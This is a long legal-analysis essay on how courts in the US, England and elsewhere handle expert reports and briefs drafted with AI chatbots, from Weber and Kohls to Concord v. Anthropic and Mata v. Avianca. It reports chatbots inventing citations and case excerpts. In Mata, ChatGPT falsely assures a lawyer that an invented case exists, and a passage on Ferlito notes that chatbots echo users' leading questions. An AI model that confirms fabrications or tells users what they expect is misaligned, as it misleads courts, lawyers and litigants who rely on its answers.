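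Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot, what sources it had used or how it worked. Judge Schopf then asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three court computers, it answered $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000, none of which matched Ranson's figure. Schopf thought that any variation at all called Copilot's reliability into question.

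The court's experiment shows that Copilot was a poor substitute for a calculator, which gives the same answer every time. But the three answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, a trivial error compared with starting the calculation three years too early. The opinion does not report the correct figure. Anyone could calculate it from the fund's published returns, and doing so would have shown how far off Copilot and Ranson were.

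The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It answered that experts should verify them first, and he took this as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. The answer is weak evidence, as a confident yes would also have been, because a chatbot generates descriptions of its own accuracy in the same way as any other text.

New York still follows *Frye*. Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept the use of AI tools to draft reports, but could not name a publication that supported him. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court had approved DNA software after a full hearing on its mathematics and the published research behind it.

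### *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*: a chatbot agrees with the expert

Joseph Ferlito was hanging up a splitting maul, a heavy axe for firewood, when its head came off and injured his nose and left eye. He sued the seller, Harbor Freight Tools. His expert, Mark Lehnert, had no engineering degree but held more than a dozen patents and had spent decades designing and making power tools. Lehnert thought the maker should have driven a metal pin through the head and handle instead of relying on glue. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head, and its answer matched his opinion.

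In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.* (2025), Judge Brown of the federal court on Long Island refused to exclude Lehnert, an expert witness. Lehnert had not tested his maul design, which included a pin, but other mauls on sale already used such a pin, and courts there accept an existing product in place of a test. He testified that he had not relied on ChatGPT, although he was "quite amazed" that it confirmed his opinion. The judge saw little risk that the chatbot had affected Lehnert's judgement.

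At the hearing, Lehnert had also called himself an engineer and implied that the seller had broken an international standard that did not exist. Brown was troubled by the exaggeration but left it for the jury, and warned Ferlito's lawyer to keep the witness from exaggerating at trial.

Ferlito's victory did little to test the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. Brown's opinion quotes the rule without the words "more likely than not" and relies on a 1994 case for the idea that judges should resolve doubts in favour of admission. The result still looks right, because Lehnert could point to products that anyone could inspect.

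### Why the two cases came out differently

Ranson and Lehnert both used a chatbot to check work they had already done, so timing alone cannot explain the different results. A better explanation is that, without the chatbot, Lehnert still had his experience and the competing mauls, while Ranson had calculations with the wrong starting date.

The judges also had different questions to decide. Schopf sat without a jury and had already admitted Ranson's reports over an objection, so he was deciding whether to believe them. Brown only had to decide whether a jury could hear Lehnert, which did not require believing Lehnert. Schopf might have believed Lehnert no more than he believed Ranson.

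ChatGPT's matching answer added almost nothing to Lehnert's opinion. The model was trained on the same sort of ordinary advice about tools that Lehnert already knew, and users who ask leading questions often get the answers they expect. Rule 703 should stop the lawyer who called Lehnert from telling jurors that ChatGPT gave the same answer. Harbor Freight's lawyer could ask about ChatGPT on cross-examination, but that would reveal its answer to them.

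### Tools that the expert cannot explain

In other cases, the expert's opinion depended on the tool. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, describe *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent dispute in Delaware. The defendant's damages expert used Derwent, a program that scored the importance of patents, but he could not explain how it calculated the scores. Its machine-learning component also seemed to have named the wrong owner for the patents in the case. The judge excluded his testimony in March 2025.

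The same expert had also used IPLytics, a program he did understand. But he gave equal weight to every factor in its score, including the number of inventors named on a patent, without explaining how any of them related to the patent's value. Understanding the software was not enough to make his opinion admissible, because under requirement (d) he also had to justify using it for this purpose.

In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, an expert submitted a 172-page report that an AI system had generated within 72 hours. He estimated that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write it. According to Drug & Device Law, the judge excluded the report in 2023 because the expert had not read the sources it cited, no standards had controlled how the system worked, and the text contained repeated paragraphs and factual mistakes.

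The blog argues that an expert who repeats a chatbot's opinion is not giving their own, and that invented citations distract judges from this deeper objection. Courts do not let one expert simply "parrot" another, and the blog would apply the same rule to an expert who parrots a chatbot. In July 2026, defendants in a copyright case made a similar argument against a witness who had asked ChatGPT whether an AI model had memorized certain works (Mealey's, *Mosaic Copyright Defendants*, 2026).

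This is a strong argument against an expert like the one in *Celsius*, who could not have answered questions about the reasoning. Drug & Device Law goes too far in saying that courts should exclude AI-generated reports unless somebody can validate how the algorithm works, which it thinks impossible for most language models. Under *Daubert*, courts consider how often a method is wrong. Researchers can measure that by running a system on questions with known answers, even if nobody can trace how it reached each one. Doctors prescribe some drugs on trial results without knowing exactly how the drugs work. Testing the system on similar questions would be a better safeguard than explaining its algorithm, but the test would have to cover the task the expert used the system for.

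English judges usually decide civil and family cases without a jury, so they can address doubts about an expert's use of AI by giving the evidence less weight. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), a social worker acting as an independent expert used Copilot in writing assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for the children. According to Jacqueline So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026), the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report and could not give the report much weight.

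### Whether the other side can demand the prompts

An opponent can challenge an expert's use of AI only after finding out about it. In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must normally provide a report. *Rule 26* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2016) requires the report to contain every opinion the expert will give, the reasons for each, and the facts or data the expert *considered*. "Considered" is a broad term, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio (2021) repeated that an opponent may see everything the expert reviewed or considered, even if the report never mentions it.

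Since 2010 the same rule has protected drafts of the report and most communications between experts and the lawyers who hire them. Courts have disagreed about whether an expert's notes count as a draft (Milbank, 2021). A prompt, the instruction that a user types into an AI system, is also hard to classify, because asking the system to search ten thousand documents resembles research, while asking it to tidy up a paragraph looks more like drafting.

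In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ruled in a dispute over an expert's use of AI. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, had sued Shell over a petroleum storage terminal in New Haven and hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, as an expert. Her team used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private server to pick out the relevant Shell documents, according to Dechert. Her report disclosed that she had used AI and listed search terms and their frequencies, Mayer Brown (2026) reports, but Shell wanted the prompts and the system's answers.

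Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) sets out the foundation's objections and the judge's replies:

- The foundation argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery, the process in which the parties must hand over evidence before trial. The judge held that the way Oreskes had narrowed down the documents was part of her method.
- The foundation relied on an agreement between the parties that protected experts' "notes". The judge held that such an agreement must be quite clear before it can block relevant evidence, and this one did not mention AI.
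- The foundation said that Oreskes had used only search terms, which Shell already had. The judge was not satisfied, because her research assistant had referred to prompts in an earlier declaration.

The ruling may not last. ACEDS describes it as a short docket entry with no written opinion, and the district judge suspended it on June 3 while he considered the foundation's objection. E&E News reports in *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* that the foundation maintains the prompts do not exist. The expert's assistant had not kept a complete log of prompts and answers, according to Alston & Bird, and the defendants suggested that the court consider sanctions.

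The magistrate judge's reasoning is persuasive on the main point, because an AI filter determines which documents the expert reads. If someone asked GPT-4o only for documents showing that Shell knew about a danger, Oreskes might never have seen those suggesting that it did not, and her opinion would lack a sufficient basis however carefully she read the rest. Without the prompts, the other side cannot repeat the search or look for what it missed. The argument is much weaker for prompts that change only the wording of a report. In September 2026, a magistrate judge in Las Vegas refused to reopen discovery over an expert who had used AI on grammar and sentence structure. The reason was delay, as the government had known for more than two months (Mealey's *Government Won't Get More Time To Respond To Expert Who Used AI*, 2026).

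An expert's prompts can also reveal bias. After an explosion at a Houston factory killed three people, residents sued 3M, accusing it of failing to service the factory's gas detectors properly. 3M's expert, Jason Autenrieth, had asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault" (Koebler, 2026, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*). The plaintiffs said ChatGPT had written more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, and their lawyers questioned him about it.

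A prompt like that can be evidence for the jury that Autenrieth was trying to help his client, much as Hobbs's job application is evidence of his bias. It also suggests to a judge that Autenrieth chose the conclusion before doing the analysis, which the Atlanta appeals court treated as a question of reliability in *Rink*. Experts presumably slanted reports before AI too, but they rarely wrote down the instruction to do so.

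### Rules that require disclosure, permission or certification

Rule 26 does not mention AI, and some judges want experts to disclose its use without being asked. In *Weber*, Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing on it. His definition of AI covers any "computational mechanism" that simulates human intelligence, which could include a lot of routine software. Other New York courts do not have to follow the ruling.

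*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, an entry on Eric Goldman's blog, objects to a special rule for AI. An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the numbers, and one who asks a chatbot for a valuation should disclose the questions for the same reason. On this view, Schopf only needed to remind experts to show their work, which would have been enough for Ranson because his real failing was that he had none to show. A special rule helps mainly when the opponent has no reason to suspect that the expert used AI.

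In November 2026 England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that experts disclose when AI has produced or informed a significant part of a report. According to So, Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, expects the declaration to cover the method and confirm that using AI was appropriate. Experts would have to name the tool only in exceptional cases. This seems too lenient for calculations, because error rates vary so much between systems that an opponent can hardly assess the risk without knowing which one the expert used.

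New South Wales is stricter. Since February 2025, a practice note of its Supreme Court has barred experts from using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. The ban does not cover tools that only correct spelling or grammar. An expert seeking permission must identify the program and explain the benefit of using it. If the court agrees, the expert must disclose which parts of the report relied on AI and keep records such as the prompts. Such records would have preserved what Ranson typed, which he could not remember.

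Ontario regulates the expert's report rather than the use of AI. Since December 2024, its civil rules have required experts to certify that they are satisfied that the authorities and other documents cited in their reports are authentic. The toxicologist would have had to look up her four articles before signing, wherever she had found them. But the certificate would not have exposed Ranson's use of Copilot, because a calculation can be wrong even when its sources are genuine.

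In the United States, individual judges have issued orders on AI, and some, including judges in Ohio, have banned it in court filings. The orders mostly address lawyers. Brewster, in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, advises lawyers to assume that the orders also cover their experts, to ask each expert about AI use, and to check the citations before filing. Brewster also suggests putting conditions on AI use in the expert's contract, so that the lawyers have a claim against an expert who breaks them. The lawyers might use money from that claim to hire a new expert, but only if the judge allows one.

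## Expert reports that cite sources that do not exist

Federal courts have reached very different results on several reports like the toxicologist's. In early 2025, a judge excluded a professor's entire declaration over three bad citations. Later that year, another court kept a report that had ten bad citations.

### *Kohls v. Ellison*: the whole declaration excluded

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without that person's consent shortly before an election, if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared one, sued to overturn the law and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block it during the case. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, responded with sworn declarations from two professors, Jevin West of the University of Washington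 and Jeff Hancock of Stanford.

Hancock's declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. One of the invented articles was "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and did not check the references it gave him.

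The plaintiffs' lawyers found that the link to that article did not work, and then that the article did not exist. When they asked the judge to exclude the declaration, Hancock admitted all three errors and described in detail how he had written it. He normally uses software to check the references in his academic articles, but he had not done so for the declaration. He stood by every point in it, including those with fake citations. Ellison asked to file a corrected version, 26 days after the deadline according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), which represents the plaintiffs.

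Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration on January 10, 2025, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*. She believed that he had cited the fake sources unintentionally, and she praised him and Ellison for admitting the errors promptly. But Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if his points were accurate. She said that fake sources waste the other side's money and the court's time, and that experts should face the same steep consequences as lawyers. She denied the request to file a corrected version as moot because she had already decided not to consider Hancock's evidence.

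Provinzino did not carry out a full Rule 702 analysis. Courts relax the rules of evidence when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, so she asked only about each professor's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility". There was no jury, so she judged credibility herself. The parties also disagreed less than the ruling suggests. In a later brief, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) quotes the state as having "no objection" to losing the original declaration if the judge refused the corrected one, so the real dispute was over the correction.

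The state still won the hearing without Hancock's testimony. Provinzino kept West's declaration and denied the injunction the same day. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, which he had labelled as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to sue.

Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, an entry in an online tracker of AI cases, mistakenly states that the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed the ruling on Hancock in February 2026. The plaintiffs appealed the denial of the injunction. The state had won, so it had no need to appeal the ruling on its expert. The long extracts from the opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, deal only with Kohls's right to sue and Franson's delay. The appeals court later refused to rehear the case,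 according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). Other judges may follow Provinzino's reasoning about Hancock, but no appeals court approved it in that case.

### *Concord v. Anthropic*: one paragraph struck

Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over its use of song lyrics. The publishers wanted a random sample of prompts and Claude's answers to find out how often users ask for lyrics, but the two sides disagreed about how large the sample should be. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, gave a sworn declaration in support of a smaller sample.

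One of Chen's footnotes gave a title and authors that did not match any real article. The rest of the citation was correct, including the journal, year, page numbers and link, which led to a real article on estimating how often rare events happen. Two other citations contained small wording errors.

Anthropic's lawyers had caused the errors. Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, explained under oath that a colleague at the law firm Latham & Watkins had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation, but Claude returned the wrong title and authors. The firm's check corrected the volume and page numbers but missed the wrong title, although someone had clicked on the link and read the article.

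The publishers' lawyers raised the error at a hearing on May 13, 2025, after discovering that the supposed authors had never worked together. Fortune (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused to let them question Chen, although she called the matter "a very serious and grave issue". She gave Anthropic time to investigate, and Dukanovic responded two days later, saying that Chen had read the real article and relied on it.

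Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) asked the judge to strike Chen's whole declaration, as Provinzino had done with an expert's declaration in *Kohls*. The publishers argued that a lawyer's account of what Chen had read was hearsay, and that the real article did not support her. Anthropic had told the court that Chen's proposed 25 percent margin of error was widely accepted for very rare events, but the article recommended anything from 10 to 50 percent.

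In *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (N.D. Cal. 2025), van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but considered the problem less serious than it had first seemed, because a person had found a real article and the expert had not handed her thinking over to a machine. Van Keulen still doubted that a careful human check could have missed that the citation gave a completely different title. She struck the one paragraph that relied on the article and, in reaching her decision, considered that the error undermined the credibility of the remaining paragraphs.

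The effect of that factor is hard to measure, though the numbers give some idea of it. Both sides expected about 6 in every 100,000 conversations to involve lyrics. At that rate, the required sample is about 1.96² ÷ (0.00006 × *e*²), where *e* is the margin of error and 1.96 reflects the agreed 95 percent confidence level. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. Anthropic's 25 percent margin required about 1 million conversations, and the publishers' 5 percent margin required about 25 million. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) gives the same figures for the two sides' proposals.

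At the hearing, both experts agreed that any margin of error from 10 to 25 percent would be statistically valid. Van Keulen chose about 11.3 percent, which meant a sample of 5 million conversations. Her figure is close to the end of the range that suited the publishers, but she was also balancing a representative sample against the burden on Anthropic. Doubts about Chen's credibility may have hurt Anthropic, but at most they raised the sample from 1 million conversations to 5 million.

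### *Khoury*: no ruling on the report

In 2020, Michael Khoury sued Utah anaesthetists under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a fraud case on the government's behalf. He accused them of using personal electronic devices when they should have been attending to patients, and of billing Medicare improperly. The case is usually cited as *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*.

His expert, who was supposed to assess whether the bills were lawful, used ChatGPT to help write his report and did not check the result. The report contained fabricated government testimony, fake citations and invented industry publications, according to Bass, Berry & Sims, the law firm that defended the anaesthetists. The firm's lawyers found the errors in July 2025, and the expert admitted in his deposition that he had used ChatGPT.

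Khoury withdrew the expert and asked permission to hire another. On August 7 the judge denied as moot the motion to exclude the report (Mealey's, *Expert Withdrawn After AI Use Causes 'Litany' of Errors* (2025)). The anaesthetists then asked her to disqualify Khoury's lawyers and pause the case, arguing that a payment would not be enough (Mealey's, *Medical Providers Want Lawyers Disqualified For Expert's AI Use* (2025)). Khoury called their request "grossly disproportional" to an error he had already tried to correct (Sawicki, *Bid For DQ From FCA Suit Over AI Use 'Drastic,' Relator Says* (2025)). The anaesthetists replied that the fabrications were so obvious that missing them amounted to "willful blindness" (Atkins, *Expert's AI Hallucinations Blamed On Attys' 'Willful Blindness'* (2025)).

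The court paused the case in August and never settled the argument. The Justice Department, which can end a suit brought on the government's behalf, told the court that continuing the case was not in the government's interests. Judge Tena Campbell dismissed it at the department's request on September 30 (Bloomberg Government's *US Gets Court to Toss Whistleblower's Anesthesia Fraud Lawsuit* (2025)).

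No judge penalised anyone in *Khoury*, although Dyer and colleagues put it at the top of a scale, above *Kohls* and *Concord*, on which a bigger error brings a bigger penalty. The defence also had testimony from a government agency that contradicted Khoury's claims, which might have persuaded the Justice Department to give up regardless of what the expert had done. The case is better evidence of practical harm, because even with the expert gone, the two sides spent weeks fighting over his report, and the court had not yet decided whether Khoury could replace him.

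### The valsartan litigation: ten bad citations and no exclusion

More than a thousand people sued over valsartan, a blood pressure drug contaminated with the probable carcinogen NDMA, and a federal court in New Jersey is handling their cases together. Dr. Sawyer, an expert for the plaintiffs, wrote a report on NDMA that cited toxicology studies, and ten of its references were faulty.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) prints parts of both sides' arguments. The two sides agreed that Sawyer had used an AI tool to look for articles, but they agreed on little else. The plaintiffs said that most of the errors were in a two-page summary of well-known facts about NDMA. They said that some were trivial, such as a broken link to a real government announcement or the right studies with the authors in the wrong order, and that none affected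 his conclusions.

The defendants said that Sawyer had copied wording from fake sources. More seriously, they accused him of testifying falsely in his deposition on May 2, 2025, when he said that the missing articles were real and that he had read them. He admitted otherwise only after repeated questions. The defendants' brief calls one of the missing articles "Yuan 2027", a date that may be a misprint. The defendants complained that nobody had yet told them which AI tool he had used, and argued that this made him worse than Hancock.

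Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge whom the court had appointed to handle such disputes, declined on September 3, 2025, to exclude Sawyer's opinions. He found that Sawyer had failed to verify his sources but that the opinions otherwise came from a reliable scientific method. He said the defendants could question Sawyer about the citations in front of the jury, and that the error might justify making the plaintiffs pay some of the defendants' costs.

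The defendants appealed to Judge Renée Marie Bumb, who did not have to decide the point. In November she threw out the first case due for trial because of unreliable testimony from a different expert, a cancer specialist with more than twenty years' experience. O'Toole Scrivo's *New Jersey District Court Excludes Unreliable Plaintiff Expert Testimony* (2026) reports that the patient had cirrhosis, the strongest risk factor for his kind of liver cancer, and that the specialist dismissed it based largely on a study of patients with hepatitis C. Bumb called her reasoning speculative and "result-oriented". She left the defendants free to renew their objection to Sawyer in another case.

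Sawyer survived the challenge despite ten bad citations, while the specialist who misjudged the hepatitis study did not. Rule 702 is supposed to work this way, because the study directly affected the specialist's conclusion, while Vanaskie thought the bad citations had not affected Sawyer's. Whether Vanaskie was right depends on the copied wording, which his ruling, as the blog quotes it, does not discuss.

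### *LeDoux v. Outliers*: the lawyer's errors end the case

Joann LeDoux, a nurse and officer in the US Army, took supplements meant to improve her thinking. She then tested positive on a military drug screen, and the Army prosecuted her. She sued the companies behind the supplements in federal court in Tacoma, Washington, claiming that they had contaminated the product with amphetamines and ruined her career (Kim, a lawyer at Dechert who writes for the defence side).

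In February 2026, Judge Tiffany Cartwright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington issued an *Order to Show Cause* (2026) requiring LeDoux's lawyer to explain why she should not be sanctioned. The defendants had given the judge tables of errors in her side's papers. Many were in the lawyer's own filings, and others were in a report by an expert, James Kababick, which had ten references that cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong details. One gave the wrong lead author, journal and year for a real article on telling similar drugs apart.

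A second expert, Ronald Shippee, cited the same articles with the same mistakes. Two people working separately would be very unlikely to make identical errors, and Cartwright suspected that the lawyer had been so involved in drafting the reports that the experts were no longer independent.

At a hearing a week later, the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI (Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026)). She eventually conceded that she had used two AI tools, that she had helped prepare the experts' reports, and that the errors came from the tools, which she claimed not to know how to use. The experts apparently checked nothing. She had also offered corrections, but Cartwright found some of them misleading.

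On July 24, 2026, Cartwright ordered the lawyer to pay $3,000 and to certify in every later filing in the case that she had independently verified the citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court*, a post on the state bar association's blog. Cartwright left the experts for later, and on August 18 she excluded one of them under Rule 702. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* quotes her conclusion that his "multiple hallucinated citations" shattered his credibility, a phrase from *Kohls*. Without him, LeDoux did not have enough evidence for a trial, and Cartwright dismissed the claims with prejudice, so LeDoux cannot bring them again.

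The exclusion ended a case that was already weak. Cartwright had excluded other experts in January on procedural grounds and had already dismissed every claim that depended on amphetamine contamination. Still, the client lost her remaining claims, a heavier penalty than the $3,000 paid by the lawyer who put the false citations into the reports.

### What explains the different results

| Case | What was false | Who introduced it | Response when challenged | What the court did |
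|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* | Two invented articles, one with the wrong authors | The expert, using GPT-4o | Prompt admission and a full explanation | Excluded the declaration and refused a corrected one |
| *Concord* | A false title and authors for a real article, plus two wording errors | Anthropic's lawyers, using Claude | A lawyer's sworn explanation within two days | Struck one paragraph and held the error against the rest |
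| *Khoury* | Invented testimony, citations and publications | The expert, using ChatGPT | Admission in a deposition, then withdrawal of the report | Did not rule on the errors |
| Valsartan | Ten faulty references | The expert, using an AI tool he did not name | Disputed, but allegedly false testimony followed by an admission | Kept the report, allowed cross-examination and suggested costs |
| *LeDoux* | Several invented or garbled references in experts' reports, and dozens of errors in filings | The lawyer, using two AI tools | Denial, then a partial admission | Sanctioned the lawyer, excluded an expert and dismissed the remaining claims |

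The number of errors explains very little of the difference in outcomes. Hancock lost his whole declaration over three errors, while the only consequence of Sawyer's ten is a possible awkward cross-examination.

The false citation in *Concord* referred to a real source, which mattered a lot. Chen's link led to the article she was relying on, so the court could check whether it supported her. A real source is less reassuring if the expert found it only afterwards. Hancock's corrected declaration would have replaced the invented articles with real ones and kept the same conclusions. A reference added after the conclusion shows that someone else agrees, but not why the expert reached that view.

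A lawyer's responsibility for the error gave Chen some protection but did not help the expert in *LeDoux*, probably because Chen had done more of the work independently. According to Dukanovic, Chen already had a view on the margin of error and had read the article that supported it, and the lawyers garbled only the footnote. In *LeDoux* the lawyer helped prepare the reports, so her errors cast doubt on whether the experts had formed their own opinions. The court in Maine had excluded an expert in *Fox v. Makin* for a similar reason, though that case did not involve AI.

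Candour seems to have helped less in these two rulings than one might expect. Hancock was open about what he had done, but Provinzino excluded his whole declaration. She imposed no financial penalty on him or the state, possibly because of that openness. Sawyer, if the defendants are right, insisted under oath that he had read articles that did not exist, yet the court did not exclude his report.

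The judges may have considered the consequences of exclusion, which varied greatly. Provinzino could exclude Hancock without much harm, because she still had West's evidence on the same subject and was making only a provisional decision. Excluding Sawyer could have affected many other plaintiffs whose cases relied on his work. But Cartwright excluded an expert knowing that the case would probably end, so concern for the client did not always prevent exclusion.

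In most of these cases, the other side had to look up every reference, write a motion and argue it. An order to pay costs compensates for that directly, but only Vanaskie suggested one. Provinzino cited the wasted time and money as a reason to exclude the evidence, but exclusion doesn't reimburse the other side.

Some of the variation may come from the judges and where they sit. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, describes a split among the federal appeals courts. It says the courts in Boston and Richmond always leave attacks on an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five others require the judge to find first that the basis is more likely than not sufficient. The toxicologist might therefore be allowed to testify in Boston but not in Seattle with the same forty references. Five cases, one of which produced no ruling on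 the errors, are too few to separate these causes.

### Whether exclusion revives the old maxim

The ruling in *Kohls* closely resembles the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything", except that nobody had lied. All five of the jury instructions compared earlier require a deliberate lie. Provinzino found none and accepted that Hancock's points might be accurate, but she still discarded all of them. Her ruling is also harsher than the surviving forms of the maxim because they allow jurors to disregard a liar's testimony but don't require it.

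She also relied on the oath, as Justices Story and Nakamoto did in defending the maxim, but they were writing about people who knowingly broke their oaths. Hancock believed his citations were real. He signed carelessly, which is a reason to check his work but a much weaker reason to reject the parts that prove accurate.

The plaintiffs had argued that West's declaration contradicted a book he had written in 2020. Provinzino wrote that this would not justify excluding him, because under Eighth Circuit case law, weaknesses in the factual basis of an expert's opinion affect its credibility, not its admissibility. Yet in the same order she excluded Hancock because he had lost his credibility.

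This inconsistency did little damage in her courtroom because she was deciding the matter without a jury. Refusing to consider Hancock's testimony would have led to the same result as considering it and not believing it. The inconsistency became dangerous when Cartwright used the phrase about shattered credibility to exclude an expert under Rule 702 and then dismissed the case before trial, a stage at which a judge is not supposed to decide which witnesses to believe. If the objection to the expert in *LeDoux* was really that he had lost the court's trust, a jury should have decided whether to believe him.

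There is also a good argument on the other side, because an honest expert can still fail Rule 702. By his own account, Hancock fell short of the professional care that the rulemakers' notes treat as relevant, since he checks the references in his academic articles but did not check these. On this view, the three citations are evidence about the reliability of his method.

This argument is strongest when a judge cannot tell how far the problem extends. If a model drafted part of a report and the expert missed three invented articles in it, the expert may also have missed a misdescribed study or an unsupported claim. The party offering the expert should have to prove that the report is reliable, so that the other side does not have to search for those errors. A party that cannot say which passages the model wrote has not met that burden.

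But the Rule 702 argument justifies excluding only the parts of a report affected by the careless method, so it would not reach the laboratory's blood tests in the toxicologist's report. A judge applying Rule 702 properly would have to go through the report and determine which parts depended on that method. Vanaskie did something like this in outline. Provinzino did not, and the order in *Kohls* contains no finding that any particular opinion of Hancock's lacked support.

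If the judge would accept the same opinions with genuine sources attached, the method has not failed, and the exclusion is a punishment. That punishment might still be right, because if courts always accepted a corrected report, an expert could submit whatever the model produced, wait for the other side to find the fake citations, and replace only those. Any errors that nobody noticed would remain. The plaintiffs in *Kohls* made a related point when they argued that Hancock could hardly have edited the text "extensively", as he claimed, and missed citations to articles that do not exist.

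The threat of exclusion also gives opposing lawyers a reason to look for false citations. Kim tells defence lawyers to check every citation and calls an organised list of errors "a litigation weapon". This checking helps accuracy, since nobody else is likely to be as thorough, but it is less helpful for deciding cases, because a lawyer who can win on a citation error has little reason to argue about whether the solvent damaged the worker's liver.

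None of these five courts let a corrected report replace a faulty one. In *Kohls* the judge refused, and in *Khoury* the case ended before the judge could decide whether to allow a new expert. Allowing corrections only under strict conditions would remove most of the problem of letting experts try again without consequences. The court could require the toxicologist to verify all forty references herself, identify every passage the chatbot wrote, and sit for another deposition paid for by the worker's lawyers. Rule 702 would be a sound reason to exclude her conclusions if they did not hold up under that review, but excluding them if they did would seem unfair to the worker.

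Sawyer's case fits the old maxim better than any of the others. The defendants accuse him of swearing that he had read articles that did not exist. If he knew that was untrue, and the articles mattered to his opinion, he met the traditional conditions for disbelieving everything a witness says. He may also have been confused about which papers he had read. Vanaskie left the defendants free to present the accusation to a jury, which could hear the deposition, decide whether Sawyer lied, and then believe as much of his report as it chose.

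## Invented authorities in lawyers' filings

Suppose the worker's lawyer files a brief defending the toxicologist, and the brief cites two court decisions that do not exist. The manufacturer cannot impeach the lawyer, because the lawyer has not testified. A brief is argument about the law and other people's evidence, so the judge need not take the lawyer's word for it. Courts have other ways to deal with a lawyer who cites invented cases, mostly penalties.

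### Rule 11, inherent power and professional discipline

In federal civil cases, the main tool against invented citations is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented decision is not existing law, and a lawyer who looked it up would almost always discover that it was invented.

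An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. After that, the judge need only find that the lawyer acted unreasonably. A judge who considers sanctions without a request must find bad faith, at least in New York's federal courts. Either way, the penalty may be no heavier than needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same.

Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings, and they can refer a lawyer to the state's disciplinary authorities, who may seek a suspension or worse. Lawyers' ethics rules forbid *knowingly* making a false statement of law to a court. In March 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court interpreted "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a lawyer who fails to review a brief properly and check its law, whereas the old maxim about lying witnesses did not cover carelessness.

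### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. His firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide case law, then to "show me more cases". ChatGPT responded with cases it had invented.

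Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after reading it for style, without looking up any of the cases. According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find most of the decisions, but neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew anything. When Judge Castel ordered them to produce copies, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. One of these, *Varghese*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim over an overbooked flight, and another cites itself as precedent.

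Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his first affidavit, he used this exchange to suggest that the chatbot had misled him. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

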